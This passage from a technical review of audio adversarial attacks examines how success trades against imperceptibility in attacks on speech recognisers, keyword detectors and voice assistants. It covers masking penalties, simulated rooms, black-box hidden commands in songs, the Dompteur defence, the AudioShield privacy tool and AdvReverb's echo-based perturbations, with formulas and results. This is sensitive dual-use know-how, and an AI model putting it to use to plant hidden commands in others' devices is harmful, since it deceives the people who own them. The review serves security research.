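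The reliable version worked much further away than the initial one and had slightly less distortion. The initial search must have been well short of the best possible result, so a better algorithm could improve both at once. The better-sounding version reduced the distortion further, from 25.2 to 21.1, but its success rate at 5 metres was half that of the reliable version. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the perturbation covering a smaller part of the recording.

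Trading range for better sound was more worthwhile for speech than for music. Fifty volunteers heard original and altered clips in random order and said whether each was an original. They correctly identified 88.9% of the originals. With speech carriers, they mistook 19.5% of the reliable clips and 39.4% of the better-sounding ones for originals. With music, the figures were 36.7% and 42.4%, so an attacker would have given up a lot of range for a small improvement.

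The method did not completely remove the effect of the device. With the better-sounding version at 3 metres, an iPhone 8 and a Samsung S7 gave success rates close to 100%, but the cheapest phone in the test gave only about 50%. The reliable version raised that to around 65%, even at 5 metres.

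## Results that seem to contradict the trade-off

Masking made Protopopov's over-the-air attack on Wav2vec2 more reliable, though he had expected a quieter, less reliable attack. He searched for a single perturbation that worked in more than 700 simulated rooms, and penalised any part of it that rose above the carrier's masking thresholds. Without the penalty, none of ten plays through a portable loudspeaker produced the target phrase. With a penalty weight of 0.15, four did, and the average WER against the target fell from 44% to 9%.

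He repeated the comparison with one part of the simulation left out each time:

| Simulation | WER, no penalty | WER, weight 0.15 | Search time, no penalty | Search time, weight 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44% | 9% | 1.0 hours | 11.5 hours |
| No device filter | 45% | 20% | 1.4 hours | 8.2 hours |
| No random timing | 83% | 24% | 0.5 hours | 5.0 hours |
| No simulated rooms | 86% | 87% | 0.3 hours | 1.1 hours |

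The sharp fall in WER in all three comparisons that included simulated rooms is better evidence than the rise from zero to four successes. If two equally good files had four successes between them in 20 plays, all four would belong to the same file about 9% of the time by chance. More plays would show which file was better, but not whether masking would help with another carrier or phrase.

### What else changed with the penalty

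The masked files also took much longer to make. The search started with a penalty weight of zero. Every ten iterations, the program transcribed the recording in all the simulated rooms and raised the weight by a fixed amount only if every transcript matched the target. The unmasked file was apparently the first to pass this test. The masked file had to pass again after each increase. The program also kept changing the random timing, so a fragile file might pass once by luck but would be less likely to pass repeatedly.

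The number of iterations grew roughly exponentially with the weight. Protopopov planned to reach a weight of 1 but stopped after 10,000 iterations, which took just over two days. He reports that masking made the attack less noticeable, though people still heard it as noise. He gives no SNR or formal listening test, so it is unclear how much quieter the attack became.

With the penalty's weight set to zero, his objective puts no limit on the perturbation, so the unmasked search could in principle have found the masked file. If that file works 40% of the time, the best file available to the unmasked search works at least as often. The unmasked search therefore stopped well short of the best perturbation. This doesn't contradict the proof that greater reliability can never take less energy, because the proof concerns the best perturbation available.

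This pattern also appears in attacks on image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that an attack is probably flawed if it succeeds less often when allowed to distort the input more. For example, in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a targeted attack that took a single gradient step succeeded less than 3% of the time, and its success rate fell as the limit on the perturbation rose. A version with ten steps succeeded far more often.

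### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the masked search ran for longer. Schönherr and colleagues ran their attack with and without masking thresholds under the same cap of 2,000 iterations, by which point the WER in simulation had levelled off. In their real-room tests at the shortest reverberation time, the thresholds improved the segmental SNR but worsened the WER, which is consistent with the trade-off. Their search could stop early if it succeeded in a simulated test room, so the two versions did not use exactly the same amount of computation, and they attacked a different recogniser. Still, their results make it less likely that masking generally improves reliability.

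Another possibility is that the penalty reduced overfitting. Protopopov used the same 700 rooms at every iteration, so the perturbation could fit details that no real room shares. A penalty might remove parts of the perturbation that help only in a few of those rooms. Reusing a small set of rooms does cause overfitting. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, expanding the reused set from 32 rooms to 128 raised success in simulation from 18% to 46%, still well below the rate with constantly new rooms. Overfitting is probably a smaller problem with 700 rooms, but it may still occur.

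Continuing the unmasked search for 11.5 hours could have helped distinguish these two explanations. Its success in real rooms would have risen if the search only needed more time, but might have changed little or even fallen if it was overfitting.

Unlike other penalties, masking might also help by steering the perturbation towards the loud parts of the carrier. A perturbation there might survive better, because echoes of loud speech could drown out one in the pause that follows, and because ordinary loudspeakers reproduce the main frequencies of speech well. Protopopov's measurements don't directly support either effect.

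In the test without simulated rooms, the WER stayed at almost 90%, so masking alone was not enough. But the test does not distinguish between the three explanations. Without simulated echoes, nothing steers the search towards perturbations that tolerate them, however long it runs and whatever penalty it uses.

### An experiment with equal computation

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could compare four versions of the attack using the same carriers, target phrases and simulated rooms. The first would have no penalty and would stop at the first complete match, like Protopopov's unmasked version. The second would also have no penalty but would keep searching after a match. The third would penalise the perturbation's energy, and the fourth would use a masking penalty. The last three would get the same amount of computation, and the two penalised versions would raise their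 penalty weights by the same rule.

Hours are a poor measure of computation because they depend on the hardware. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on image classifiers, instead counts the forward and backward passes through the model. The same count would work for a speech recogniser.

The researchers would then test the files in the simulated rooms used for the search, in simulated rooms kept out of it, and in several real rooms. Each explanation predicts a different result:

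| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Longer search | The three long searches do about equally well in real rooms, and all beat the short one |
| Less overfitting | Both penalised versions beat the long unpenalised search in new rooms, but not in the rooms used for the search |
| A specific benefit of masking | The masked version also beats the version with an energy penalty in real rooms |

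More than one explanation could be partly right. The comparison would need to include an energy penalty, because otherwise an advantage for masking could come from having any penalty at all. It would also need many carriers, with one success rate per file, so that repeated plays of the same file are not counted as independent evidence.

The researchers would have to report the SNR and run a listening test for every version, because a long search without a penalty might produce a reliable attack only by making the perturbation louder. They should also repeat the experiment with twice as many passes, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends. If the search without a penalty eventually matched the one with masking, masking would have made the search faster without making a better final result possible.

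### Three kinds of movement

The trade-off curve gives the highest SNR possible at each success rate, and an attack can lie on the curve or below it. A change to an attack can therefore do one of three things.

Designing an attack to work in more rooms can move it along the trade-off curve, making it more reliable but noisier. In the earlier example with three rooms and two frequency bands, an attacker who used both bands well needed 7 dB more noise to cover all three rooms instead of one.

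It can move the attack towards the curve, which may improve both reliability and SNR. In the same example, an attacker who covered all three rooms by making only one band louder could gain 5 dB by also using the second band.

It can also shift the curve itself by changing the conditions. If the three rooms were more alike, even an attack with one band could cover them all with little extra noise. A more suitable carrier, an easier phrase, a closer microphone, or a method that alters the recording in ways the old method did not allow can also shift the curve.

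Nobody knows where the true curve is. *AttackBench* (2024) deals with this problem for image classifiers by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image. It then scores each attack by how far its results fall short of this combined result. Scionis and colleagues call the combined result the attack frontier, and choose groups of attacks that come close to it with a limited number of passes through the model.

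They compared their groups with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 defended classifiers. With perturbations measured by the sum of their absolute changes, their groups matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 classifiers with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. More computation can evidently change which attack looks best. A better search can also improve the best known results without changing the true trade-off curve, so a paper may appear to shift the curve when it has only shown that earlier attacks were further from it than anyone knew.

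### Where the contrary results belong

Protopopov's masked search found a file that was both less noticeable and more reliable than the one from the unmasked search, so masking seems to have moved the attack closer to the trade-off curve. But we can't place either file on an SNR curve without knowing its SNR, and masking can lower the SNR even when it makes an attack sound better.

*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* shows that two measures of imperceptibility can disagree at the same success rate. Its attack, fed directly to the recogniser rather than played over the air, made it transcribe all 100 recordings as "open the door", with or without masking. Masking worsened the mean SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB but improved the PESQ quality score from 3.3 to 4.0. Increasing the weight on masking brought the PESQ score close to its maximum of 4.5, but beyond a certain point some attacks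 failed.

The choice of measure matters even more for the attacks that Ettenhofer and colleagues made with simulated rooms. For the phrase "It is manifest that man is now subject", replacing the energy penalty with masking raised the share of successful searches from 54% to 74% and reduced the simulated WER from 50% to 28%. The SNR fell from 17.5 to 2.3 dB, so by that measure the result seems to fit the trade-off. But across all the phrases, listeners ranked the masked attacks higher for quality, and by that measure masking improved both success and imperceptibility.

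All four of their variants ran for at least 5,000 iterations, so a longer search is a less likely explanation than in Protopopov's case. Their masking penalty also loosened the limits on the search, whereas his restricted a search that previously had no limit. Theirs replaced a penalty on all added energy with one that ignored energy below the masking thresholds, which allowed the masked search to add more sound, and it did. The advantage disappeared in a real office, where both versions failed.

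*Beyond Waveform Robustness* gives better evidence that a penalty can guide a search. The penalty in its untargeted attack discourages unstable speech features and excess energy above 6 kHz. With direct input, removing the penalty made the attack weaker and the audio worse. The attack uses 50 steps, so extra search time probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper suggests that the penalty keeps the features close to ones that the attack's waveform generator can turn into natural speech.

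Increasing the penalty beyond a small weight improved the audio but gradually weakened the attack. A small penalty apparently brought the attack closer to the trade-off curve, and a larger one then moved it along the curve. However, the search ran for only fifty steps, and an attack without the penalty might do as well if given more steps.

Two results from earlier sections fit the same explanation. Yakura and Sakuma moved towards the trade-off curve when they added recorded room responses to their search. They also got higher SNRs with a pop song than with a cello suite, which reflects a shift in the curve itself. The lower WERs that Schönherr and colleagues got from a wide range of rooms are harder to classify because their matched rooms were imperfect.

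### Direct-input strength and survival after playback

Researchers who compare attacks only as audio files may pick the wrong one for use over the air. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) compared two kinds of attack on four public CLAP models, which identify sounds such as sirens and gunshots by matching them with written descriptions. The study did not test speech recognisers.

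One attack added a small perturbation to an existing recording. The other generated a new recording, such as a different cat's meow, and steered it so that the attacked models would misclassify it. Two separate audio models checked whether the result still resembled the intended sound, and at least one had to be 90% confident that it did.

With direct input, the perturbation attack often did as well as generated audio or better. On one of the four models, it produced the chosen label for 90% of clips from a collection of everyday sounds, compared with 86% for generated audio. On a collection of city sounds, the figures were 84% and 79%. But when Torp and colleagues reduced the clips to 8,000 samples per second and converted them back, generated audio still succeeded about 74% of the time on both collections, while the perturbation attack's success rate fell more. Compression, filtering and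 added noise had similar effects.

They then played the clips through a small studio loudspeaker, on a noisy street and in a parked car, and recorded them from about half a metre away. The louder of two perturbation attacks remained effective against the four models used to make the attacks. Its SNR was about 7 dB lower than the quieter one's, so this part of the result fits the usual trade-off.

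Against Audio Flamingo 2, a model that neither attack had used, generated audio produced the chosen label 18–19% of the time after re-recording with an iPhone, compared with 1–12% for perturbations. Generated audio also led with direct input, by 8% to 3% on everyday sounds and 31% to 13% on city sounds, so playback does not explain the whole gap. The software distortions are clearer evidence that the two attacks degrade at different rates, because those tests used a model that both attacks had targeted.

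The generated recordings have no original to subtract, so their SNR can't be calculated and they can't be placed on the trade-off curve. Torp and colleagues didn't run a listening study, so it is unknown whether people would accept the generated meows as ordinary ones.

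## How attackers choose between success and quietness

A program that searches for a perturbation needs a rule for choosing between a loud one that nearly always works and a quiet one that often fails. Researchers have written this rule in four main ways and often combine several in one attack.

### Caps, penalties and stages

The simplest rule is a hard cap. The program makes the target phrase as probable as it can while keeping every sample of the perturbation within a limit:

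$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \max_t|\delta_t|\le\epsilon$$

A cap does not favor perturbations well below it, so an attacker who wants a quieter file has to lower $\epsilon$ and search again, as Carlini and Wagner did. A cap on the peak tends to spread the perturbation over the whole recording. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* caps the total energy instead, which allows higher peaks in a few places.

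The second rule charges for noise instead of forbidding it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,q(\delta)$$

The penalty $q$ measures how noticeable the perturbation is, such as by its energy or the amount by which it exceeds the masking thresholds. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra loss the attacker will accept for a given reduction in $q$. Suppose the program has found two candidates. Candidate A is loud and reliable, with a loss of 0.2 and a penalty of 5. Candidate B is quieter and less reliable, with a loss of 1 and a penalty of 1.

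| Weight $\lambda$ | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | B |

An attacker who uses a weighted penalty can miss a compromise. A third candidate with a loss of 0.7 and a penalty of 3 would lie between the other two on both measures, but no weight would give it the lowest total. An attacker who instead capped the penalty at 3 would choose it. Trying only different weights may therefore leave gaps in the trade-off curve.

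The right weight also differs from one recording to the next, so the third rule adjusts it during the search. A simple version is

$$\lambda_{\text{next}}=\begin{cases}u\,\lambda & \text{if the current file works}\\ d\,\lambda & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}\qquad u>1>d>0$$

Qin and colleagues use a rule of this kind. They check for failure less often than for success, which gives the search time to recover. In the example, a program that started with a weight of 0.1 would choose A. Because A works, the weight would rise past 0.2 and the program would switch to B. If B then failed, the weight would fall again. The search ends close to the point of failure, so the finished file's margin depends largely on the test used to decide whether a file works. A file that only had to pass in one simulated room will have little margin in another.

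The fourth rule splits the search into two stages. The first finds a perturbation that works, and the second starts from it and makes it harder to hear:

$$\delta_1=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),\qquad\text{then}\qquad \min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,q(\delta)\ \text{ from } \delta_1$$

Qin and colleagues used two stages because a masking penalty worked badly on its own. Without a limit on the perturbation's size, it was hard to fool the recogniser and push a large perturbation below the masking thresholds at the same time. They first found a small perturbation that fooled the recogniser under a size cap, then removed the cap and applied the penalty with an adjustable weight.

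The result of a two-stage search depends heavily on where the first stage ends. *Whispering Under the Eaves* compares its single-stage method with two methods that first find a loud perturbation and then make it quieter. The paper suggests that these two did worse because the second stage tends to get stuck at a poor solution.

Carlini and Wagner also reduced the noise needed for a single phrase. Their first version kept making every letter more probable, including letters that were already right. An improved version stopped once a letter was the most probable, and gave each letter its own weight. This lowered the average peak of the perturbation from 31 decibels below the recording's peak to 38 decibels below it. However, part of the reduction came from leaving the target letters a smaller margin over the alternatives, so the quieter files were only sure to work when DeepSpeech used its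 simplest method of turning probabilities into text.

### Masking and simulated rooms together

Qin and colleagues' masked attack made the Lingvo recogniser produce the exact target for all 1,000 recordings when the audio was fed to it directly. The targets were full sentences about as long as the originals. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

Making the attack work despite echoes took more steps. The program first found a perturbation that worked in one simulated room. It then raised the cap by a fixed amount and searched for one that worked in several random rooms at once. For the final version, it added the masking penalty. The researchers tested 100 recordings in simulated rooms and repeated their listening tests with the new files.

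| Recording | Exact transcript in simulated rooms | WER | Listeners who heard noise | Listeners who picked out the original | Pairs called different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31.4% | 15.4% | 6% | – | – |
| Robust | 63.0% | 14.5% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Robust and masked | 49.7% | 23.0% | 83% | 89% | 71% |

The transcripts in the first row are scored against the true sentence, and those in the other two against the target.

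Listeners who compared the two attacks found the masked one less distorted 91% of the time. But about 83% of people still heard noise in it, compared with 23% for the masked attack made for direct input. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their robust examples are much easier to tell from clean audio, even with masking.

Masking may also have reduced reliability more than the table shows. Only 81% of the robust files completed the masking stage, because the rest never worked in eight randomly chosen rooms at once. If the 49.7% rate covers only the files that completed it, the rate for all the robust files is about 40%.

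When Qin and colleagues raised the cap further, increasing the extra allowance by a third, success rose only from 63.0% to 64.6%, although they write that a higher cap can always improve robustness. They never got these files to work when played through a real loudspeaker. In 2026, Protopopov still described over-the-air attacks as typically detectable by ear.

### An explicit trade-off term

Szurley and Kolter put the balance into a single number between 0 and 1:

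$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \alpha\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,q(\delta)$$

With $\alpha=1$, human hearing has no effect on the attack, and lower values put more weight on quietness. Szurley and Kolter penalize all the added energy, though less at frequencies where the masking threshold is high, whereas Qin and colleagues penalize only sound above the threshold. With Szurley and Kolter's setting, each 10-decibel rise in the threshold cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

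With "open the door" as the target, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to just 0.8 was enough to produce the rise in PESQ described earlier. At 0.4, PESQ was almost at its maximum, and errors in the transcript appeared only at 0.3. For this one short phrase, the attacker could therefore improve the sound a great deal without making the attack less successful. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* calls the results "virtually imperceptible to listeners", but it tested them with PESQ instead of human listeners.

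The playback tests are much weaker evidence. Szurley and Kolter simulated rooms during the search but played the files in an anechoic chamber, which removes the echoes the simulation was meant to handle. Schönherr and colleagues object that no natural environment has these properties.

The error rates are also hard to interpret. In the test with two loudspeakers, three of four plays were perfect and the reported average WER was 0.5 when the recogniser used a language model. If that were a percentage, the fourth play would have had a WER of 2%, which is impossible for a phrase of fewer than 50 words. The figures are probably fractions or counts of wrong words. With one loudspeaker at a moderate volume, the averages were 3.0 and 4.0, depending on how the recogniser chose its words. Either way, the typical play was far from the target.

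The two-loudspeaker result was better, but it comes from four plays with the microphone about 15 centimetres away. The paper gives no PESQ scores for the files played aloud, so it is unclear whether any were both quiet and reliable.

### Phrase, carrier and audience

Some of the attacker's most important choices, such as the target phrase, are outside the formula. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target raised the distortion by about 0.1 decibels, so 20 more characters would add about 2 decibels. A longer original recording made the attack easier and roughly offset this increase. They suggest that a long recording contains more sounds to reuse, and that the attacker can silence the rest. Silencing speech is comparatively easy. They could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing with a perturbation more than 45 decibels below the recording.

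The length of a short command is a poor guide to how quiet the attack will be. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tried 60 phrases on a commercial transcription service with direct input, and all of them worked. The SNR was 38.1 dB for "what time is it" but only 9.1 dB for "how old are you", which is also four words long. Differences in the carrier audio may explain some of that gap.

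Hiding a sentence in music can require more distortion than hiding it in speech. When Carlini and Wagner used classical music without vocals, the distortion averaged 20 decibels below the carrier, compared with 31 for speech. But music can also hide the distortion better. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, tried songs, sirens and passing trains, and found that songs worked best for both success and concealment. They started with ten soft and popular songs and dropped five whose altered versions were easier to notice, so their results come from favourable carriers. In a separate test with 100 chart songs, each of four commands worked in 56 to 60 songs.

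Attackers can also differ in how many failures they will tolerate, and researchers' definitions of success reflect this. The table shows how often a file that works on 10% of plays would pass each of three published standards, if plays were independent.

| Study | Standard | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | All of 20 plays | Practically zero |
| Zheng and colleagues | At least 1 of 3 plays | 27% |
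| Chen, Yuan and colleagues | At least 2 of 30 plays | 82% |

When Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 30 attempts, success levelled off at 70% after 17. The remaining files presumably failed for reasons that did not change between plays.

An attacker has no need for an adversarial example if nobody is within earshot. In tests on commercial devices by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, an ordinary synthetic voice speaking the command worked in all 80 plays, while their hidden commands worked in 46 of 80, so an attacker accepts the lower rate only to avoid being noticed.

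### When the attacker does not know the recogniser

Like an unknown room, an unknown recogniser usually requires a stronger perturbation, because the perturbation has to work on several possibilities instead of one. White-box attacks often fail completely on an unknown recogniser. An earlier method by Yuan and colleagues had worked on Kaldi, but when Chen, Yuan and colleagues played songs made with it to four kinds of commercial device, none of the 80 plays succeeded.

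Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence of how much quietness attackers give up, in decibels. They fed audio directly to DeepSpeech and did not use its parameters. Two earlier methods that had access to the recogniser's internal scores reached average SNRs of about 18.5 dB. Their own method, Occam, used only the final transcript and reached 12.7 dB. However, the earlier methods succeeded with only 10% and 63% of files, while Occam succeeded with all of them, so the higher SNRs may partly reflect easier files.

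The published results against commercial systems are as follows:

| Attack | Conditions | Success | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | Direct input, transcripts available | 100% of files | 14.4 dB |
| Zheng and colleagues' second attack | Over the air, no feedback from the device | 52% of files within three plays | 9.7 dB |
| *Devil’s Whisper* | Over the air | 98% of commands in at least 2 of 30 plays | 7.9–12.1 dB, depending on the device |

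Occam's search starts with audio that already produces the target phrase, then reduces the noise while making sure the audio still produces it, so its 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks. Five other methods that started this way also scored 100%, but their average SNRs were only 6.2 to 8.5 dB. Attacks of this kind can therefore be compared only by SNR.

Zheng and colleagues' second attack had an SNR 4.7 decibels lower than Occam's and succeeded about half as often. It had to work over playback and without feedback, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The loudspeaker was only about 15 centimetres from the device.

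*Devil's Whisper* seems to contradict the argument, since its SNRs are well above the 2 dB or less in Yuan and colleagues' over-the-air attacks on a recogniser whose workings they knew. But it used selected songs, a very lenient standard of success and often a shorter distance. A fair test would change only what the attacker knows and keep the phrase, carrier, distance and success standard the same.

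A few decibels can make a large difference to listeners. Zheng and colleagues played Occam files at several SNRs to 30 volunteers:

| SNR | Sounded normal | Noise | Someone talking | Recognised over half the command on first hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 36% | 38% | 26% | 3% |
| 14 dB | 28% | 35% | 37% | 7% |
| 10 dB | 9% | 15% | 75% | 26% |
| 6 dB | 0% | 5% | 95% | 44% |

The kind of perturbation still matters. In a separate test of the over-the-air attack, at an SNR close to 10 dB, volunteers recognised only 6.4% of the commands on first hearing.

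Chen, Yuan and colleagues show the same thing more directly by comparing their attack with a crude alternative, a song mixed with a synthetic voice speaking the command. They adjusted the song's volume once to match the attack's success rate and once to match its SNR.

| Version | Plays that worked | Mean SNR | Recognised over half the command on first hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 46 of 80 | 10.9 dB | 0% |
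| Spoken command, similar success | 42 of 80 | 3.3 dB | 43% |
| Spoken command, same SNR | 9 of 80 | 10.9 dB | – |

At a similar success rate, the attack gained almost 8 decibels in SNR. None of the 70 respondents could make out the command, although 66% heard noise and 16% heard someone talking. All nine successes in the last row came from one command, "take a picture". The louder mix of that command had a slightly higher SNR than the attack, but 60% of people identified it, compared with none for the attack.

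Companies can also change a recogniser without telling anyone. Files that fooled Apple's Siri in January 2019 stopped working that July. An attacker who expects such changes has another reason to make the perturbation stronger than it needs to be on the day of the test.

### Protecting speakers from transcription

Some researchers use perturbations to defend people against automatic surveillance. *Whispering Under the Eaves* describes AudioShield, software that alters a person's voice before it reaches a call. The user wants eavesdropping software to fail and the person on the other end to hear clear, pleasant speech. The listener can know about the alteration, so preserving voice quality matters more than hiding the change.

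Untargeted attacks are easier because any sufficiently wrong transcript will do. Occam's untargeted attacks averaged 32.4 dB, 18 dB higher than its targeted ones, though any change to the transcript counted as success. AudioShield is stricter and requires at least 50% of characters to be wrong. It also has to work on unfamiliar recognisers and apply the same precomputed perturbation to whatever the user says.

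AudioShield makes its changes inside a speech generator. An encoder $E$ turns the voice into a list of numbers, the program adds the perturbation to them, and a decoder $D$ turns the result back into sound:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f(D(E(x)+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\tau$$

The full objective also has a term that helps the perturbation work on other recognisers. The search still uses a target phrase $y$, although the user doesn't care whether it appears. The cap $\tau$ limits the change to the encoder's numbers rather than to the sound, so the researchers measure quality with NISQA, an automatic rating from 1 to 5, instead of SNR.

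Raising the cap improved protection but made the speech sound worse. With a cap of 0.5, AudioShield protected 90.6% of clips against Google's service, and the speech had a NISQA score of 2.45, compared with 3.99 for unaltered speech. At 0.6, the score fell to 1.72. The researchers chose 0.5, which protected an average of 82% of clips against four commercial services. Listeners gave the speech 2.9 out of 5, well above the 1.2 to 1.6 they gave three rival methods but still mediocre for a phone call. They rated only the quality of the clips, so the scores don't show how many words they understood.

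When the researchers played the altered speech to three voice assistants from 10 to 50 centimetres away, 62 of 90 tests counted as protected. They played each clip three times and kept the best result, which makes sense for an attacker who needs one success but not for a speaker who needs protection every time. Even at 82% per sentence, if the results were independent, the chance of protecting ten sentences in a row would be only about 14%. The test was too strict in another respect, because it counted a clip as a failure if the assistant gave no response, although a blank transcript would also protect the speaker.

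On live calls, delay matters as well as success and sound quality. In a test with ten clips, AudioShield protected 87.5% of the results from the four services and got a listener rating of 3.1, but it added 0.4 seconds of delay. The competing methods added less than a hundredth of a second but sounded much worse.

Other users may need to preserve particular features of speech rather than pleasant sound. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) considers recordings that clinicians share and eavesdroppers might intercept. It describes an earlier method, by Zhu and colleagues, that disrupts transcription while preserving rhythm and intonation. For a recording meant to help detect dementia, penalizing changes to those features could be more useful than penalizing audible noise.

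## Attacks that can be heard but are meant to sound ordinary

AudioShield's users can let people hear the change to their voices as long as it sounds pleasant. Some attackers also let people hear the perturbation, but disguise it as an echo, music or ordinary speech. If nobody minds the sound, the attacker might be able to make it as strong as necessary without having to choose between success and quietness.

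Chen, Lu and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind, concluding that *AdvReverb*, which disguises the perturbation as room echo, overcomes the trade-off between attack success and imperceptibility. Before building it, they measured that trade-off for attacks that simply add a perturbation to a recording.

### The trade-off in three kinds of software

They attacked the keyword detector BC-ResNet, the speaker identifier ECAPA-TDNN and the speech recogniser Wav2vec2. They added perturbations to 1,750 spoken keywords, 1,200 clips of known speakers and 120 longer utterances. For each system, they tried three constraints on the perturbation: a cap on its peak, a penalty on its energy, and Qin and colleagues' masking penalty. They then loosened each constraint step by step.

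In all nine combinations, the success rate rose to nearly 100% while the SNR and PESQ fell. Attacks on the keyword software needed the smallest perturbations and attacks on the speech recogniser the largest, presumably because it is easier to imitate one of 35 keywords than a whole sentence. Each search ran for a fixed number of steps, so the results don't show how little noise would have been enough. But the same pattern appeared in three tasks with three kinds of restraint, which is good evidence that the trade-off is not specific to one recogniser.

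Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the attacks at the lowest distortion where each passed 95% success. Music was a better carrier than speech in most cases. With masking, the altered music had an SNR above 21 dB and a PESQ score of about 4. They suggest that music covers the perturbation better because it has fewer silences.

Thirty volunteers then listened to original and altered clips, some through a loudspeaker half a metre away and some through earphones. They scored each clip from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be a noisy adversarial example. The equal error rate, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.07 for the peak cap and 0.06 for the energy penalty, so people spotted these attacks easily. It was 0.28 for masking, which would make masking the attacker's best choice if listeners were the only obstacle.

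### A defence that removes what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, built a defence against masked attacks. Their filter calculates a masking threshold for each moment and frequency of the incoming audio, much as an attacker would, and deletes everything that is too quiet:

$$T(n,k)=\begin{cases}S(n,k) & \text{if } |S(n,k)|>H(n,k)+\Phi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

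$S$ is the sound at time $n$ and frequency $k$, $H$ is the threshold, and $T$ is what the recogniser receives. The margin $\Phi$, in decibels, makes the filter stricter. If the threshold is 45 decibels and the margin is 6, the filter deletes anything up to 51 decibels, including some sounds that people can hear. A second filter removes frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 Hz.

The filter cannot separate the carrier from the perturbation, so a slight change to a loud part of the speech could in principle pass through it. In practice, attackers seem unable to succeed with such changes alone.

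Eisenhofer and colleagues also retrained Kaldi on filtered speech so that it would learn to do without the missing sounds. Retraining lowered its word error rate on filtered speech from 8.7% to 6.1%. Ordinary Kaldi had an error rate of 5.9% on normal speech.

An existing masked attack never worked against the new system. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, so the search could account for both filters. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". In the table, a recording counts as a success if any of four searches with different settings worked, and the segmental SNR is calculated from the quietest successful version.

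| Recogniser | Attack | Successes | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | Unmasked | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi | Masked | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | Adapted | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | Adapted | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | Adapted | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | Adapted | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
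| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | Adapted | 0 of 50 | – |

A stricter filter made the attack noisier and less reliable. The paper's headline figure is 24.33 dB more noise than the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, but it comes from the 12 dB margin, where the attack succeeded with only two files. At 9 dB, it succeeded with 27 files, and the difference was still about 16 dB.

The first two rows show the usual trade-off again, since masking reduced the number of successful attacks by 13. The drop was much larger with music as the carrier, from 45 successes out of 50 to 3 on ordinary Kaldi.

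The defence makes the recogniser less accurate. At a margin of 14 dB, the word error rate on clean speech was 7.8%. All these attacks were fed directly to the recogniser as files. Eisenhofer and colleagues expect that playback would force the attacker to add even more noise, in which case a milder filter might be enough, but they did not test this.

The researchers recruited 355 people online to rate the sound quality of attacks on both systems. The ratings differed strongly between versions, and they conclude that Dompteur made attacks clearly noticeable. Their main statistical test is weaker support for this than it looks, because it also included the clean original and a deliberately bad version, which would have produced a large difference even if the attacks had all sounded alike.

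Chen, Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they put the same kind of filter in front of their three systems, the masked attack's success rate dropped sharply, in some settings to zero. An adapted version reached success rates of 0.92 to 1.00, but its equal error rate was 0.07, so listeners detected it as easily as an attack with a simple cap on the peak.

### An echo instead of added noise

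Against such a filter, the attacker needs a perturbation that is loud enough to survive and ordinary enough to ignore. Chen, Lu and colleagues chose reverberation because people hear it in every room. A real room turns a recording $x$ into $x*r$, where $r$ is the room impulse response. *AdvReverb* replaces the usual $x+\delta$ with

$$x' = x * r'$$

where $r'$ is an impulse response that the attacker has altered.

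A single altered response would filter the whole recording in the same way, giving the attacker little control over individual words. The program therefore cuts the speech into separate sounds, such as the "g" in "golden", and merges those that are too short. Each piece starts with the same response from a real room, and the search changes each copy separately. The program blends neighbouring pieces where they meet, because an abrupt join would click.

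For $K$ pieces, the search solves

$$\min_{r'_1,\dots,r'_K}\ \ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|r-r'_k\|_2+\|x*r-x'\|_2\Big)$$

The first term falls as the target output becomes more likely. The second keeps every altered response close to the real one, and the third keeps the finished recording close to how it would sound with a natural echo. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between success and naturalness.

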